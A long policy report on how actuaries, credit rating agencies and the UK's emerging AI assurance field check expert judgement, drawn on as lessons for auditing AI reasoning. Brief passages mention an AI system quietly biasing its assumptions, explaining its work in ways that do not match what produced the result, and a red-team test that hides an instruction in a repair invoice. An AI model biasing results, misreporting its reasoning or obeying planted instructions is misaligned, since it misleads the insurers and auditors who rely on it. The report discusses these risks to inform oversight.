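An actuary giving an opinion on an insurer's $500 million of motor reserves first compares the claims data with the accounts. If the claims file shows $310 million of payments for the year and the ledger shows $322 million, someone has to explain the $12 million difference before any projection is worth making.

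Then the actuary sets the assumptions. Suppose the insurer has paid $120 million so far on last year's accidents. In earlier years it had paid 60% of the eventual cost by this stage, which implies a total of $200 million, with $80 million still to pay. But if a backlog means it has paid only 54% this time, the total is about $222 million, with $102 million still to pay. An actuary who assumed 60% would underestimate the unpaid claims by more than a fifth.

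A second method that ignores payments could expose this. If customers have reported 40,000 claims and the average claim costs $5,500, the total is $220 million. The actuary can't tell from the two totals alone which is right, but now has a reason to ask the claims department about its workload. The actuary also varies each assumption in turn to see which matter most.

The actuary can state that $500 million makes a "reasonable provision" for unpaid claims, which doesn't promise that it will be enough. The actuary can instead call the reserves deficient or excessive, exclude part of them from the opinion, or decline to give an opinion. A US opinion on this kind of insurance must also address the risk that claims will cost materially more than expected.

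"Reasonable" covers a range. If the actuary accepts anything from $460 million to $530 million, the insurer's $500 million reserve passes, but so would $465 million. A company that wants to look profitable can therefore stay near the bottom of the range and still get a clean opinion every year.

### Standards for the reasoning

US actuaries follow written rules about what a good argument must contain, and AI auditors have no such rules. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* covers models and has applied since October 2020. Its definition of a model includes non-quantitative models, so it could plausibly cover the prose in the insurer's argument. The bank supervisors' definition leaves that prose out. Under the actuarial standard, the actuary should confirm that the model suits its purpose, test its formulas, and check its output against past results or another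 model where appropriate.

The Actuarial Standards Board addresses the insurer's most worrying problem, the ten defensible choices that all lower the total. It warns that assumptions can look reasonable individually while optimism in several of them makes the result unreasonable. The actuary should therefore judge the assumptions together by asking whether the output makes sense. The board leaves the method to the actuary, so this check is only as good as the actuary's own idea of what the total should be.

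Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), which covers communication, a report should set out its methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another actuary qualified in the same field to appraise the work. An AI auditor could use this as a first test and send back an argument that a competent outsider couldn't check.

Under the same standard, the actuary who issues a report is responsible for each assumption in it unless the report names someone else. If another party chose an assumption and the actuary thinks it is clearly unreasonable, the actuary must disclose that. An actuary who isn't qualified to judge the assumption, or can't do so without a lot of extra work, should disclose that instead.

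This last option could become a loophole. Suppose an AI system chose the settlement pace at step 17 and the actuary writes that judging it was beyond the scope of the assignment. An actuary who did this for all ten choices would be vouching for very little. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, the US disciplinary board, warns in an article on the standard that actuaries can't escape responsibility for something material just by stating that they relied on someone else. They have to review it for reasonableness themselves.

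The standard is under revision. The American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026) invited comments on the latest draft until June 1.

### A second pair of eyes

British actuaries also have a professional standard on checking each other's work. *APS X2* (2026) requires members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) to consider whether someone else should review any work they are responsible for. They weigh the work's difficulty, its consequences, the judgement it requires and the chance of error. They must also consider independent peer review, by someone who took no part in the work and could have taken responsibility for it. Any review should come early enough to change the conclusions.

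The rule is flexible, and in places weak. Members must consider having their work reviewed and be able to justify their decision, but review isn't always required. The IFoA's *Review of Actuarial Work* (2026), the guidance on the standard, gives the example of Carlos, a consultant who works alone and worries that paying a reviewer would use up too much of his fee. He may take the cost into account, and he can ask his client to pay for the review or let the client's own actuaries do it. If he can't find a suitable reviewer, he should reconsider taking the job.

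The reviewer can work for the same company and doesn't have to be an actuary. The IFoA warns that differences in seniority can make a reviewer reluctant to challenge the person responsible. These rules would be easy to copy for AI reasoning audits, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers find, so a company could follow them with a reviewer who misses most errors.

### Who may sign

US actuaries usually study for their exams while working. Fellowship, the highest level, commonly takes six to ten years, and on many exams roughly half the candidates fail at each sitting. To sign a statutory opinion, an actuary also needs at least three years of relevant experience reviewed by someone already qualified to sign, and normally 30 hours of continuing education a year.

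Passing the examinations doesn't entitle an actuary to sign every kind of opinion. In 2025, according to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities* (2026), actuaries asked the board whether a property and casualty specialist could certify health insurance rates, and whether a life insurer's appointed actuary could sign a health insurer's annual statement. AI auditors would need a similar rule, because someone who can judge an argument about motor claims may be unable to judge one about a cancer drug.

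In Britain, the IFoA's *Professional standards* describes practising certificates for some of the most senior regulated roles and a separate quality scheme for firms. The IFoA has more than 32,000 members, including students, according to Actuarial Post's *CISI and IFoA unite to boost actuaries ethical AI skills*. In 2005, the UK had only about 4,500 fully qualified practising actuaries, so even a profession with a legal role and a long history can be quite small.

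AI may make it harder to train new actuaries. Hulme's *Professionalism in the Age of AI* quotes Tim Geddes of the disciplinary board, who worries that computers are taking over much of the work that taught actuaries their craft. Three years of supervised experience are less useful if the trainee has mostly watched software produce the estimates.

### How often discipline follows

The US disciplinary board, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, investigates complaints for five actuarial organisations. It can recommend a penalty, but the actuary's own organisation decides whether to impose it. In 2025, the board received 19 new complaints and closed nine cases, recommending discipline in two. From 1992 to 2025, it closed 716 cases and recommended discipline in 61, an average of fewer than two a year.

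Actuaries use the board far more often for advice. In 2025 it answered 114 confidential requests, on topics such as using Microsoft's Copilot and other AI tools in calculations, pressure from managers to sign defective rate filings, and signing an opinion when others had done most of the work. A new profession would probably benefit from such a service early on, because its members would face problems that no rule yet covers.

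The small number of penalties is weak evidence of how well US actuaries reason, because the board depends on complaints from people who notice bad arguments. Few outsiders can notice them, since insurers normally keep the detailed report behind a reserve opinion confidential. Of the 24 complaints open during 2025, 15 alleged a lack of competence, but only three alleged a breach of a technical standard.

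### Equitable Life

A system that relies on actuaries' signatures can fail badly, as Britain's did with Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual life insurer. Equitable closed to new business in December 2000 and cut the value of its customers' policies the following July. It had sold pensions with a guaranteed annuity rate, which set a minimum income for each pound saved. The Geneva Association (2016), an insurance research body, reports that Equitable stopped selling these pensions in 1988, but that they still made up 20% of its liabilities in 2000.

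Suppose a customer retired with £100,000 and a guaranteed income of £11,000 a year, when the market rate would have given £8,000. Buying £11,000 a year at market prices would cost £137,500, so the guarantee was worth an extra £37,500. Equitable avoided most of this cost by paying a smaller final bonus to customers who used the guarantee. If it cut this customer's savings to about £73,000, the guaranteed rate would give only £8,000 a year. In 2000, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that Equitable couldn't do this.

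Penrose investigated the collapse for the government and reported his findings in *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry*. A minister told Parliament in March 2004 that Penrose thought an insurer with £32 billion in funds should, on the face of it, have survived £1.5 billion of claims (Hansard, 2004). But Equitable had been awarding bonuses beyond what its assets could support, so it had little left when the ruling came.

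The appointed actuary was supposed to warn the board and the regulators. From 1991 to 1997, Equitable's appointed actuary, Roy Ranson, was also its chief executive. Penrose found that Ranson had not told the board about the risks to customers without guarantees, and that the non-executive directors depended so heavily on him that they had almost no influence over actuarial decisions. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman describes the appointed actuary's central role in regulation as that of a "whistle-blower", which would have required Ranson to report on himself. Penrose left it to the courts and the profession to decide whether he had breached his duties.

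The two inquiries put different weight on concealment. According to Hansard, Penrose found that Equitable's references to the guarantees did not properly disclose their nature and extent to the regulators. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that Equitable's earlier returns had disclosed the guarantees fully, and faulted the regulators for not considering what the new bonus policy meant for customers who held them. Both findings can be right, since they may concern different years. An auditor can fail because a document is missing or because nobody connects two documents already in the file.

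A later appointed actuary at Equitable wrote a side letter about a reinsurance contract under which another insurer would share the cost of the guarantees. Under the terms recorded in the letter, the parties would cancel the contract, rather than renegotiate it, if claims exceeded £100 million. The regulator did not know about the letter, and Penrose noted that it would have given the contract less weight if it had. An AI auditor who sees only the files that support an argument could likewise give that argument too much weight.

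### What the Morris Review changed

The government then asked Derek Morris to review the whole profession. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) concluded that self-regulation had not protected the public. The profession's standards were weak, ambiguous or too narrow, and people thought commercial interests had influenced them. Nobody actively monitored whether actuaries followed the standards. The profession was also too inward-looking and slow to modernise.

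Morris also found that clients couldn't judge what they were buying. Many admitted that they didn't scrutinise their actuary's advice or have anyone else do so, and fewer than 10% of contracts went out to tender each year. Buyers of AI reasoning audits would probably have the same difficulty, so competition alone wouldn't drive out bad auditors.

The review considered continued self-regulation, self-regulation under an independent overseer, and full regulation by statute. Morris thought continued self-regulation wouldn't restore confidence. Under full statutory regulation, the existing regulators might write inflexible rules into law and would leave some actuaries unregulated, while a dedicated regulator would cost too much for a profession of 4,500. He chose independent oversight by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which already oversaw accountants.

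The FRC set up a board to write technical standards, while the profession kept its role in education, ethics and discipline. The Professional Oversight Board, another part of the FRC, began overseeing the profession in April 2006, according to its report *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations* (2006). The insurance regulator had separately abolished the appointed actuary role in life insurance in December 2004, and required a life insurer's auditors to take advice from a reviewing actuary. HM Treasury's review strongly supported this change, which added an expert check that Equitable's board had lacked.

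The FRC's oversight still rests on an agreement with the profession. *The future of UK actuarial regulation* (IFoA, 2025) reports that the government planned to give that oversight a legal basis but dropped the plan in December 2025. The IFoA welcomed the decision, having warned that legislation could raise costs and make the profession less competitive. The warning may be right, but without legislation the FRC still relies partly, after two decades, on the cooperation of the body it oversees.

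### An error that a profession shared

Better oversight can stop one person from controlling both a company and its actuarial advice, but it does less to prevent a mistake that nearly every expert makes. Long-term care insurance pays for nursing homes and help at home. US insurers that sold it in the 1980s and 1990s generally expected many more customers to drop their policies than did. If 5% drop out each year, about 360 of 1,000 customers remain after twenty years, ignoring deaths. If only 1% do, about 820 remain, so the insurer has more than twice as many people who might claim.

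Low interest rates and longer claims made the shortfalls worse. In January 2018, General Electric said it expected to put about $15 billion into its insurance business over seven years, largely because of long-term care policies. Actuaries with the right credentials had been signing opinions on reserves for such policies for years.

This doesn't show that credentials are useless, since nobody can count the errors they prevented. The product was new, and the insurers had little experience to learn from. Under the US modelling standard, an actuary without reliable company data can use industry data. This is sensible, but it can lead every company to the same wrong figure, which a similarly trained peer reviewer is likely to accept. AI auditors who all learned from the same examples, or relied on the same model, would have this problem. Some reviewers should therefore come from other fields,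 and some estimates should use other data.

### Signing for an AI system's work

Actuarial bodies have mostly responded to AI by applying their existing rules. The IFoA's May 2026 guidance gives the example of Jessica, who heads an insurer's actuarial reporting team. The finance operations director wants to use a generative AI tool to check data and set assumptions for the quarterly valuation, and says it will also reduce the need for review because it "can be trusted" once tested. The IFoA answers that Jessica remains responsible whether the team uses generative AI, a spreadsheet or a pocket calculator, and must still decide how much review is appropriate.

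That is right about responsibility, but the calculator is a poor guide to how much review the work needs, because a calculator doesn't make assumptions about how fast claims will settle. By the institute's criteria, work that involves more judgement and more chances of error deserves more review. With the AI tool, Jessica's team might therefore spend less time producing the valuation and more time checking it, though under the guidance she decides how much review is needed.

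The American approach is similar. Hulme explains that no single US actuarial standard covers AI, and that actuaries should apply the existing standards on modelling, data, risk classification and communication. The American Academy of Actuaries' discussion paper, *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI*, isn't binding. In Britain, the FRC (2024) added examples on AI models to its guidance, covering bias, understanding, governance and stability.

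Canada may go further. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Review of the Standards of Practice* (2026) announced in May that revisions to the standards themselves were under consideration. US insurance regulators have been working on an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*. Such a tool could help a regulator decide which insurers to examine, but it wouldn't replace an actuary's opinion on a particular reserve.

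Under the existing US rule on other people's models, an actuary who can't see inside a model should at least disclose relying on it and make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limits. An actuary can learn from a textbook how language models generally work and still not know why one used a particular settlement pace.

Geddes, quoted by Hulme, thinks actuaries will need ways to question these tools as they question human staff, because the output may arrive in nearly final form. A junior colleague who chose the settlement pace can say which records they looked at, and the actuary can open the same records. An AI system will also answer, but its answer may not describe what produced the figure. The actuary can learn more by running the system again with an invented backlog in the claims data, and shouldn't sign if the estimate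 stays at $480 million.

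## Credit rating analysts and those who inspect them

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A committee at the rating agency votes on the grade, whereas an actuary signs an opinion alone. The scale runs from AAA (Aaa at the agency Moody's) down to the grades for borrowers in default, and each step is called a notch. Investors rely on ratings without redoing the analysis, much as an insurer's board would rely on an AI reasoning audit.

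Regulators also rely on credit ratings. Under a 2004 rule, the NAIC converts agencies' ratings of bonds that insurers own into its own grades, which affect how much capital an insurer must hold. If the insurer keeps its $500 million in bonds, inflated ratings could leave it with too little capital even if its estimate of claims is right.

### From an analyst's case to a committee's vote

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to sell $200 million of bonds. An analyst at a rating agency studies its accounts, questions its managers and enters its debts and profits into a model, which produces an initial rating of BBB. The agency's published method lets the analyst adjust that rating for factors the model omits. The analyst proposes BBB+, one notch higher, arguing that the chain owns most of its shops and could sell some to repay its debts. A committee reads the case, questions the analyst and votes.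 The agency then publishes the rating and monitors the chain's results. If the results change, the committee may vote again.

The step from BBB to BBB+ is a judgement, and US rules are meant to make such judgements visible. According to a staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2025), agencies must disclose with each rating the method used, the quality of the information and how sensitive the rating is to their assumptions. For asset-backed securities, which pay investors out of a pool of loans, the agency must also record why a rating differs materially from the one its model implied. An AI auditor could likewise record the reason whenever a verdict differs from the result of a checklist or a second estimate.

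### Who pays for the rating

The supermarket chain usually pays for its own rating. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, the borrower picks the agency and can pick another next time, so the agency has a reason to be generous. The borrower can also approach several agencies and use the highest rating, a practice called rating shopping.

Defenders of the issuer-pays model answer that an agency depends on its reputation. If bonds it rated AAA kept defaulting, investors would stop trusting its ratings and borrowers would stop buying them. And because borrowers pay, the agency can give its ratings to everyone, so a small pension fund sees the same grade as a large bank and outsiders can check the agency's record.

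Reputation is only a partial safeguard, because bad ratings can take years to show and investors can't easily switch agencies. The rules of many investment funds and some bond indices name the agencies whose ratings they accept. According to the SEC, the three largest agencies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) issued 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and still had 94% at the end of 2023, although many of their top-rated mortgage securities had failed in between. Most of those ratings are of government debt. Their share was 67% in asset-backed securities, so rivals can win business from them.

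Making investors pay for ratings creates other conflicts of interest. A large subscriber may own bonds that would gain value from an upgrade, or may want low ratings on new bonds so that those bonds pay more interest. People who don't subscribe also lose access to the ratings.

Another option is to stop borrowers from choosing their rating agency. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to asset-backed deals. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the report, from December 2012, but the SEC never set up such a system. Assigning agencies would more directly remove the pressure to please the client than changing who pays would, though nobody knows how well it would work for ratings.

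### The error in Moody's model

A constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) was a ten-year note that paid investors a high fixed return by selling insurance against corporate defaults on a larger sum than the investors had put in. The SEC (2010) investigated how Moody's had rated these notes. Moody's had to build a model for them because they were new. In September 2006 it gave the first ones its top grade, Aaa, and by the end of the year it had rated notes from twelve issuers.

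In January 2007, a Moody's analyst in New York looked into why an investment bank's model gave a different result from Moody's on another deal. The analyst found a coding error in Moody's model that had raised its results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers. Three notches is the difference between Aa3 and Aaa. The eleven issuers' notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

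A committee of senior staff in Europe had to decide what to do. On January 24, one member wrote to the chair that the risk to Moody's reputation was very important. The member was inclined to minimise the effect on the ratings and accept "unstressed parameters that are within possible ranges", rather than allow any hint of a bug.

Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but did not change the ratings, and on April 27 the committee voted not to downgrade the notes. Members reasoned that the notes were generally performing well, so a downgrade would seem groundless unless they announced the error. They also considered Moody's bad press in Europe, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and their wish not to validate a competitor's criticism. Moody's rules forbade them to consider any of these three factors. The notes' performance was at least relevant, but a few good months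 are weak evidence that a ten-year note deserves the top rating.

The committee finally began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions and not mentioning the error. The Financial Times revealed it that May, and Moody's investigated the matter and dismissed three managers. The SEC declined to bring a fraud case because it wasn't sure that US law covered decisions made in Europe.

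In the January e-mail, the committee member proposed choosing a set of individually defensible values to keep the ratings from falling, which is the fault that would worry the insurer most. The SEC could establish the motive because someone had written it down, but an AI system may leave no such record.

Moody's easily found the error once someone compared its model with an independent one. It failed to correct the ratings because the people deciding worked for Moody's, and a correction would have embarrassed the firm. Having five or more senior people vote gave no protection because they shared the same interest. Concern for reputation is supposed to keep ratings honest, but it led them to leave these ratings alone. It encourages accuracy only when outsiders are likely to discover mistakes. An AI auditor who approved the reserves and later learned that step 17 was false would face the same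 temptation, so a duty to report such errors should apply whether or not the auditor's firm agrees that they matter.

### What the SEC's examiners may judge

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US rating agencies new duties. An agency must keep effective controls over how it applies its rating methods, and its board must approve those methods. It can't issue a rating if anyone who helped to determine it also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations. When an analyst leaves to work for certain clients, the agency must review whether the prospect of the job affected the analyst's ratings, and revise them if necessary. The SEC's rules also require an agency to promptly publish significant errors in its methods that could change current ratings. Analysts need no licence, and each agency sets its own standards of training and competence.

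The SEC's staff examine every registered agency at least once a year. They read the files for a sample of ratings and check whether the agency followed its own methods. But the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or methods, so its staff don't assess whether a rating is any good, and they say registration is not a "seal of approval".

This limit makes sense because a government that could overrule ratings might press agencies to go easy on its own debt, or on a bank it wanted to protect. But it also means that an agency can follow a poor method perfectly and still pass inspection. An inspector of AI auditors with the same limit could confirm that an auditor had kept notes on all forty steps, but could not object that the auditor had missed the false one.

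The same failings recur over many years. In 2013, according to Carrier Management (2013), SEC staff found that one large agency and five smaller ones hadn't followed their own methods, that four smaller ones had failed to separate analysis from business, and that most had kept inadequate records. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reported that agencies were again not adhering to their own criteria. In the examinations that ended in September 2024, the SEC's staff reported more than two dozen findings at eight of the ten agencies. They classed three as material, meaning serious enough to undermine the quality or objectivity of ratings or to suggest possible fraud:

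- An analyst at a large agency voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and dismissed the analyst.
- A medium-sized agency left out a method it should have applied to one borrower. Several committees reviewed that rating over about five years before a chair noticed.
- A senior employee involved in sales at a small agency discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings, and the agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

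An AI auditor can learn the most from the missing method. Reviewers in other fields also struggle to notice omissions, and the committee didn't notice this one despite meeting repeatedly. The agency responded by expanding its checklist, requiring a senior person to confirm that the committee's papers are complete, and adding voters. The checklist probably helps most, because extra voters who read the same incomplete papers are likely to miss the same thing.

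Other findings were less serious but relate closely to the cases above. One large agency's procedures didn't provide for prompt publication of every kind of error the rule covers, seventeen years after the Moody's committee voted not to disclose one. A small agency that had to hand over the model outputs behind certain ratings instead gave examiners a summary it had written for them. An AI company could likewise give auditors a summary in place of transcripts.

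The staff mostly recommend changes, but they can refer a case to the SEC's enforcement division. Agencies usually comply, but one small agency had still not fixed a problem from 2022, when staff found that it didn't appear to gather and analyse all the important facts before rating a borrower. Britain's regulator has also looked at how agencies check themselves and, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026), found room for improvement in their governance and in how they monitor existing ratings.

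### Patterns in judgement and in careers

Researchers outside the SEC are free to ask whether ratings were right. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the payments into slices, the safest of which is paid first. They compared the size of the AAA slice that a leading agency's model supported with the size the agency approved. If the model supported $700 million of a $1 billion deal and the agency approved $800 million, the extra $100 million rested on judgement.

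The agency often approved more than its model supported, and it tended to add most where the model supported least. The deals with large adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Such adjustments could be legitimate, since no model captures everything, but if they had reflected real strengths, these deals should have held up about as well as the others. The study covers one type of product in an exceptional crisis, so it doesn't show that analysts' judgement is generally harmful.

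The method could help with AI reasoning because examining many arguments together can reveal a lean that is invisible in any one of them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 AI-written reserve arguments, each with ten choices between defensible assumptions. If each choice were independent and equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, all ten would lower it in about one of the 1,000 arguments. If an inspector found 200 such arguments, chance would be a very poor explanation. But the assumptions might have a common cause, such as a mild winter, so the inspector would still have to compare the estimates with what the claims eventually cost.

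Analysts' career prospects also affect their judgement. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2020) found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts and less likely to promote those who downgraded often. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative had about twice the chance of promotion. An analyst could therefore harm their prospects by giving clients bad news.

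Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving, but not those of the other companies they covered. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence that the chance of a job at an investment bank can also encourage analysts to be accurate, as a way to show their skill. A complete ban on such moves therefore looks too broad. Reviewing a departing auditor's recent verdicts on the new employer would address the bias towards future employers and still let auditors build careers.

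### Private ratings and small agencies

An AI reasoning audit would usually go only to the client, so it would resemble a private rating more than a published one. An agency gives a private rating only to the borrower or to selected investors. Insurers often use these ratings to work out how much capital they must hold against a loan, and a higher rating lets them hold less. Private ratings lack the free access that defenders of issuer-pays emphasise, and the wider market can't see the reasoning behind them. The SEC's staff think this makes rating shopping a more acute problem for them.

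The NAIC compared private ratings with those of its own valuation office. According to press coverage reproduced in *ESMA public response annex*, the original version of that study found that smaller agencies tended to rate investments about three notches higher than the office did, and larger agencies about two. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported on another study, which concluded that ratings in the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate risk. The NAIC's office may be too strict, but inflated ratings are a plausible explanation when the client wants a high grade and nobody else sees the rating.

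The NAIC has since adopted a process for challenging a rating that doesn't seem to assess risk reasonably. It also sought bids for help in checking the rating agencies, because its existing system could amount to "blind reliance". Anyone who depends on AI auditors' verdicts would need a similar way to challenge them.

Staffing is also a reason for caution, because analysts at some agencies may have little time for each rating. At the end of 2023, the ten US-registered agencies had 5,460 analysts, including supervisors, and about 2.1 million ratings outstanding. Leaving out government debt, that is about 90 ratings per analyst. S&P had about 98 per analyst on the same basis, while Egan-Jones, a small agency that issues many private ratings, had 14,249 ratings and 20 analysts, or about 712 each. In a working year of 2,000 hours, an S&P analyst could spend about 20 hours on each rating and an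 Egan-Jones analyst less than three. These averages are rough, because one borrower can have many ratings that need little separate work, but it is hard to explain a sevenfold difference that way alone.

The SEC revoked Egan-Jones's registration to rate government debt and asset-backed securities in January 2013, and the firm applied to return in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that the SEC doubted whether the firm had adequate resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". The SEC rejected the application in August 2026, and Egan-Jones then set out how it still hoped to win registration. The SEC can therefore refuse an agency that seems to lack adequate resources, though it can't tell the agency that a rating is wrong.

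Egan-Jones also clashed with the SEC over a rule that limits an agency's dependence on any one client. The rule bars an agency from issuing ratings requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. In March 2026, the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones (SEC, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) traced the dispute to one client's request for an unusually large number of ratings. The SEC had earlier given another agency, KBRA, a temporary exemption.

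A similar limit would suit auditors who check arguments for insurers and banks, because they could find plenty of clients. Auditors of the leading AI developers would find it much harder to meet. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least eleven to keep each below 10% of its revenue, and there are too few leading developers for several specialist firms to have that many clients each.

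## The United Kingdom's attempt to make a profession of AI assurance

Bank validators, actuaries and rating analysts work under rules that developed over decades, often after something went badly wrong. The British government wants a profession of AI assurance to develop faster. It measured the market in 2024, published a plan in September 2025, and in June 2026 asked a group of professional and standards bodies to write a code of ethics and a skills framework. The plan concerns AI systems and the organisations that use them, so it doesn't yet offer much to an insurer that wants someone to check forty steps of an AI's reasoning.

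### What the firms examine

In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in Britain and that they employed about 12,572 people. It put their gross value added, which is the value of what they sold minus the cost of what they bought in, at £1.01 billion. That is about £80,000 per worker.

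Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance. The largest group is the 225 AI developers, who know most about how the models work but also have the most to gain from a favourable assessment. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups thought assurance from a profit-seeking developer alone would not be trustworthy. The other 215 firms either sell assurance alongside other services or adopt AI and do their own assurance in-house. They employ about 4% of the workers, or roughly 500 people.

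The government often repeats a forecast that the UK's AI assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes this conditional on Britain removing the barriers to widespread use of AI. Reaching that figure would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The department's 2024 report had projected £6.53 billion, or growth of about 18% a year, if the market kept growing as it had over the previous five years. The lower figure is the better guide because it doesn't depend on the success of policies that had barely started. Neither figure shows how many auditors Britain will have, since the market includes consultants, trainers and software as well as people who examine AI systems.

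The firms and public bodies examine different things. Some, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), check how organisations manage their AI. BSI is working with more than 100 organisations that want a certificate for this, and also tests algorithms and data sets using an international standard for measuring bias. Advai, a British company founded in 2020, attacks AI systems to find their security weaknesses (red teaming). The government's AI Security Institute studies the dangers of the most advanced models. In the United States, METR has investigated how OpenAI's agents behave.

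The insurer could hire several of these and still not learn whether its argument holds. A bias tester would check whether the system's estimates were consistently worse for some groups of customers. A red team might hide an instruction in a repair invoice and see whether the system obeyed it. A management auditor would ask who approves the system's output. None of them would normally ask the claims department about its backlog. METR's investigators did read reasoning closely, but they did so to explain what the agents had done.

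People in the field leave the same gap when they describe the skills they need. At a conference of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change divided the work into oversight, performance and design. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports that she would want a data scientist to assess performance and perhaps an organisational psychologist to assess governance. Someone judging the reserve argument would need to understand statistics as a data scientist does, but would also need to know insurance and be practised at finding faults in long arguments. Miller did stress that the assessor must understand the particular use, since a cancer-detection tool and a recruitment system need different checks.

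### The September 2025 roadmap

DSIT identified four problems in the market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. DSIT cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Technical standards were still developing, so it was unclear what requirements AI systems and those who check them should meet.

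Firms also struggled to find people with the right mix of skills. The Alan Turing Institute studied AI auditors for the department and found that all of them need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they work in. They must also judge an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Employers mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. The published findings don't list the ability to judge whether a long argument supports its conclusion, so an auditor could have every listed skill and still approve step 17.

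The third problem was that companies often withhold information from auditors, either to protect trade secrets or because they don't know what auditors need. DSIT's list of the information an auditor might require includes training data, the model's answers, the algorithm and its parameters, and records of how people oversee the system. It leaves out the reasoning trace and the record of an agent's actions, which may matter more than the training data in an audit of reasoning.

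The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves as a way around the secrecy problem. These are protected computing environments in which an outsider can test a model without the developer handing it over. A similar arrangement could let the insurer's auditor plant a false backlog in the claims data and rerun the system.

The last problem was that testing methods weren't keeping up with AI and investors had little incentive to pay for new ones. DSIT promised an £11 million innovation fund, with applications to open in spring 2026. In September 2026, the trade association techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

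To improve quality, the department considered certifying people, certifying methods and accrediting firms. Certifying a method would mean, for example, giving a quality mark to a firm's procedure for a bias audit. This would make services more consistent, but could be slow and expensive. Under a similar scheme for cybersecurity products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed out because of the cost. A certificate could also lead people to think experts agree on a method when they don't, and discourage firms from improving it.

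Accreditation of firms would require general rules that suited all of them. DSIT judged the field too young for such rules, because firms sell very different services and few standards exist to assess them against. A rule written for red teams, for example, would be of little use in assessing a firm that reviews policies.

The department therefore chose to start with people. It eventually wants a professional certificate or register, possibly beginning with auditors, whose work is more settled than the rest of the field. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets one standard of competence for security workers and recognises specialisms within it.

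Starting with people rather than firms is reasonable, because a code of conduct and a list of skills are useful before anyone has settled the methods. But assessing whether a person audits AI well requires the same agreement about good work as assessing a firm. DSIT partly accepted this, since it thought that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately would also be premature.

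### The consortium

In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to prepare for a profession of AI assurance. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. The founding members also include BSI, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The consortium's initial term is one year.

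BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium should deliver in that year:

- a framework of the skills and knowledge that practitioners need
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering those who follow it
- a map of the information that each kind of assurance requires
- recommendations on data standards and on how the British rules should fit with those of other countries
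- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify its members or only register them

The choice between certifying and registering people matters because joining a register may require only accepting a code. A client would then know that practitioners have promised to be honest and independent, but not whether they can find a false assumption. Most of the journal reviewers who missed two thirds of the planted errors were presumably honest too. A register without a test of skill could do harm if clients took it as proof of competence.

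The consortium's members are well suited to writing standards, but some have a stake in the result. BSI sells certification and training, and BCS could gain members and fees from a new register. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because most people who know the field work in it. The Morris Review of British actuaries found that people thought commercial interests had influenced that profession's standards, so the consortium would do well to let outsiders comment on its drafts before it adopts them.

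The consortium does not appear to have published the code or the skills framework by early December 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a meeting on September 28, said that the code, the framework and the information map were under way, and that the field still had no agreed list of competences and no professional body. On November 30, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) reported only that the consortium was "driving work on the profession". The consortium isn't late, since its year runs until June 2027.

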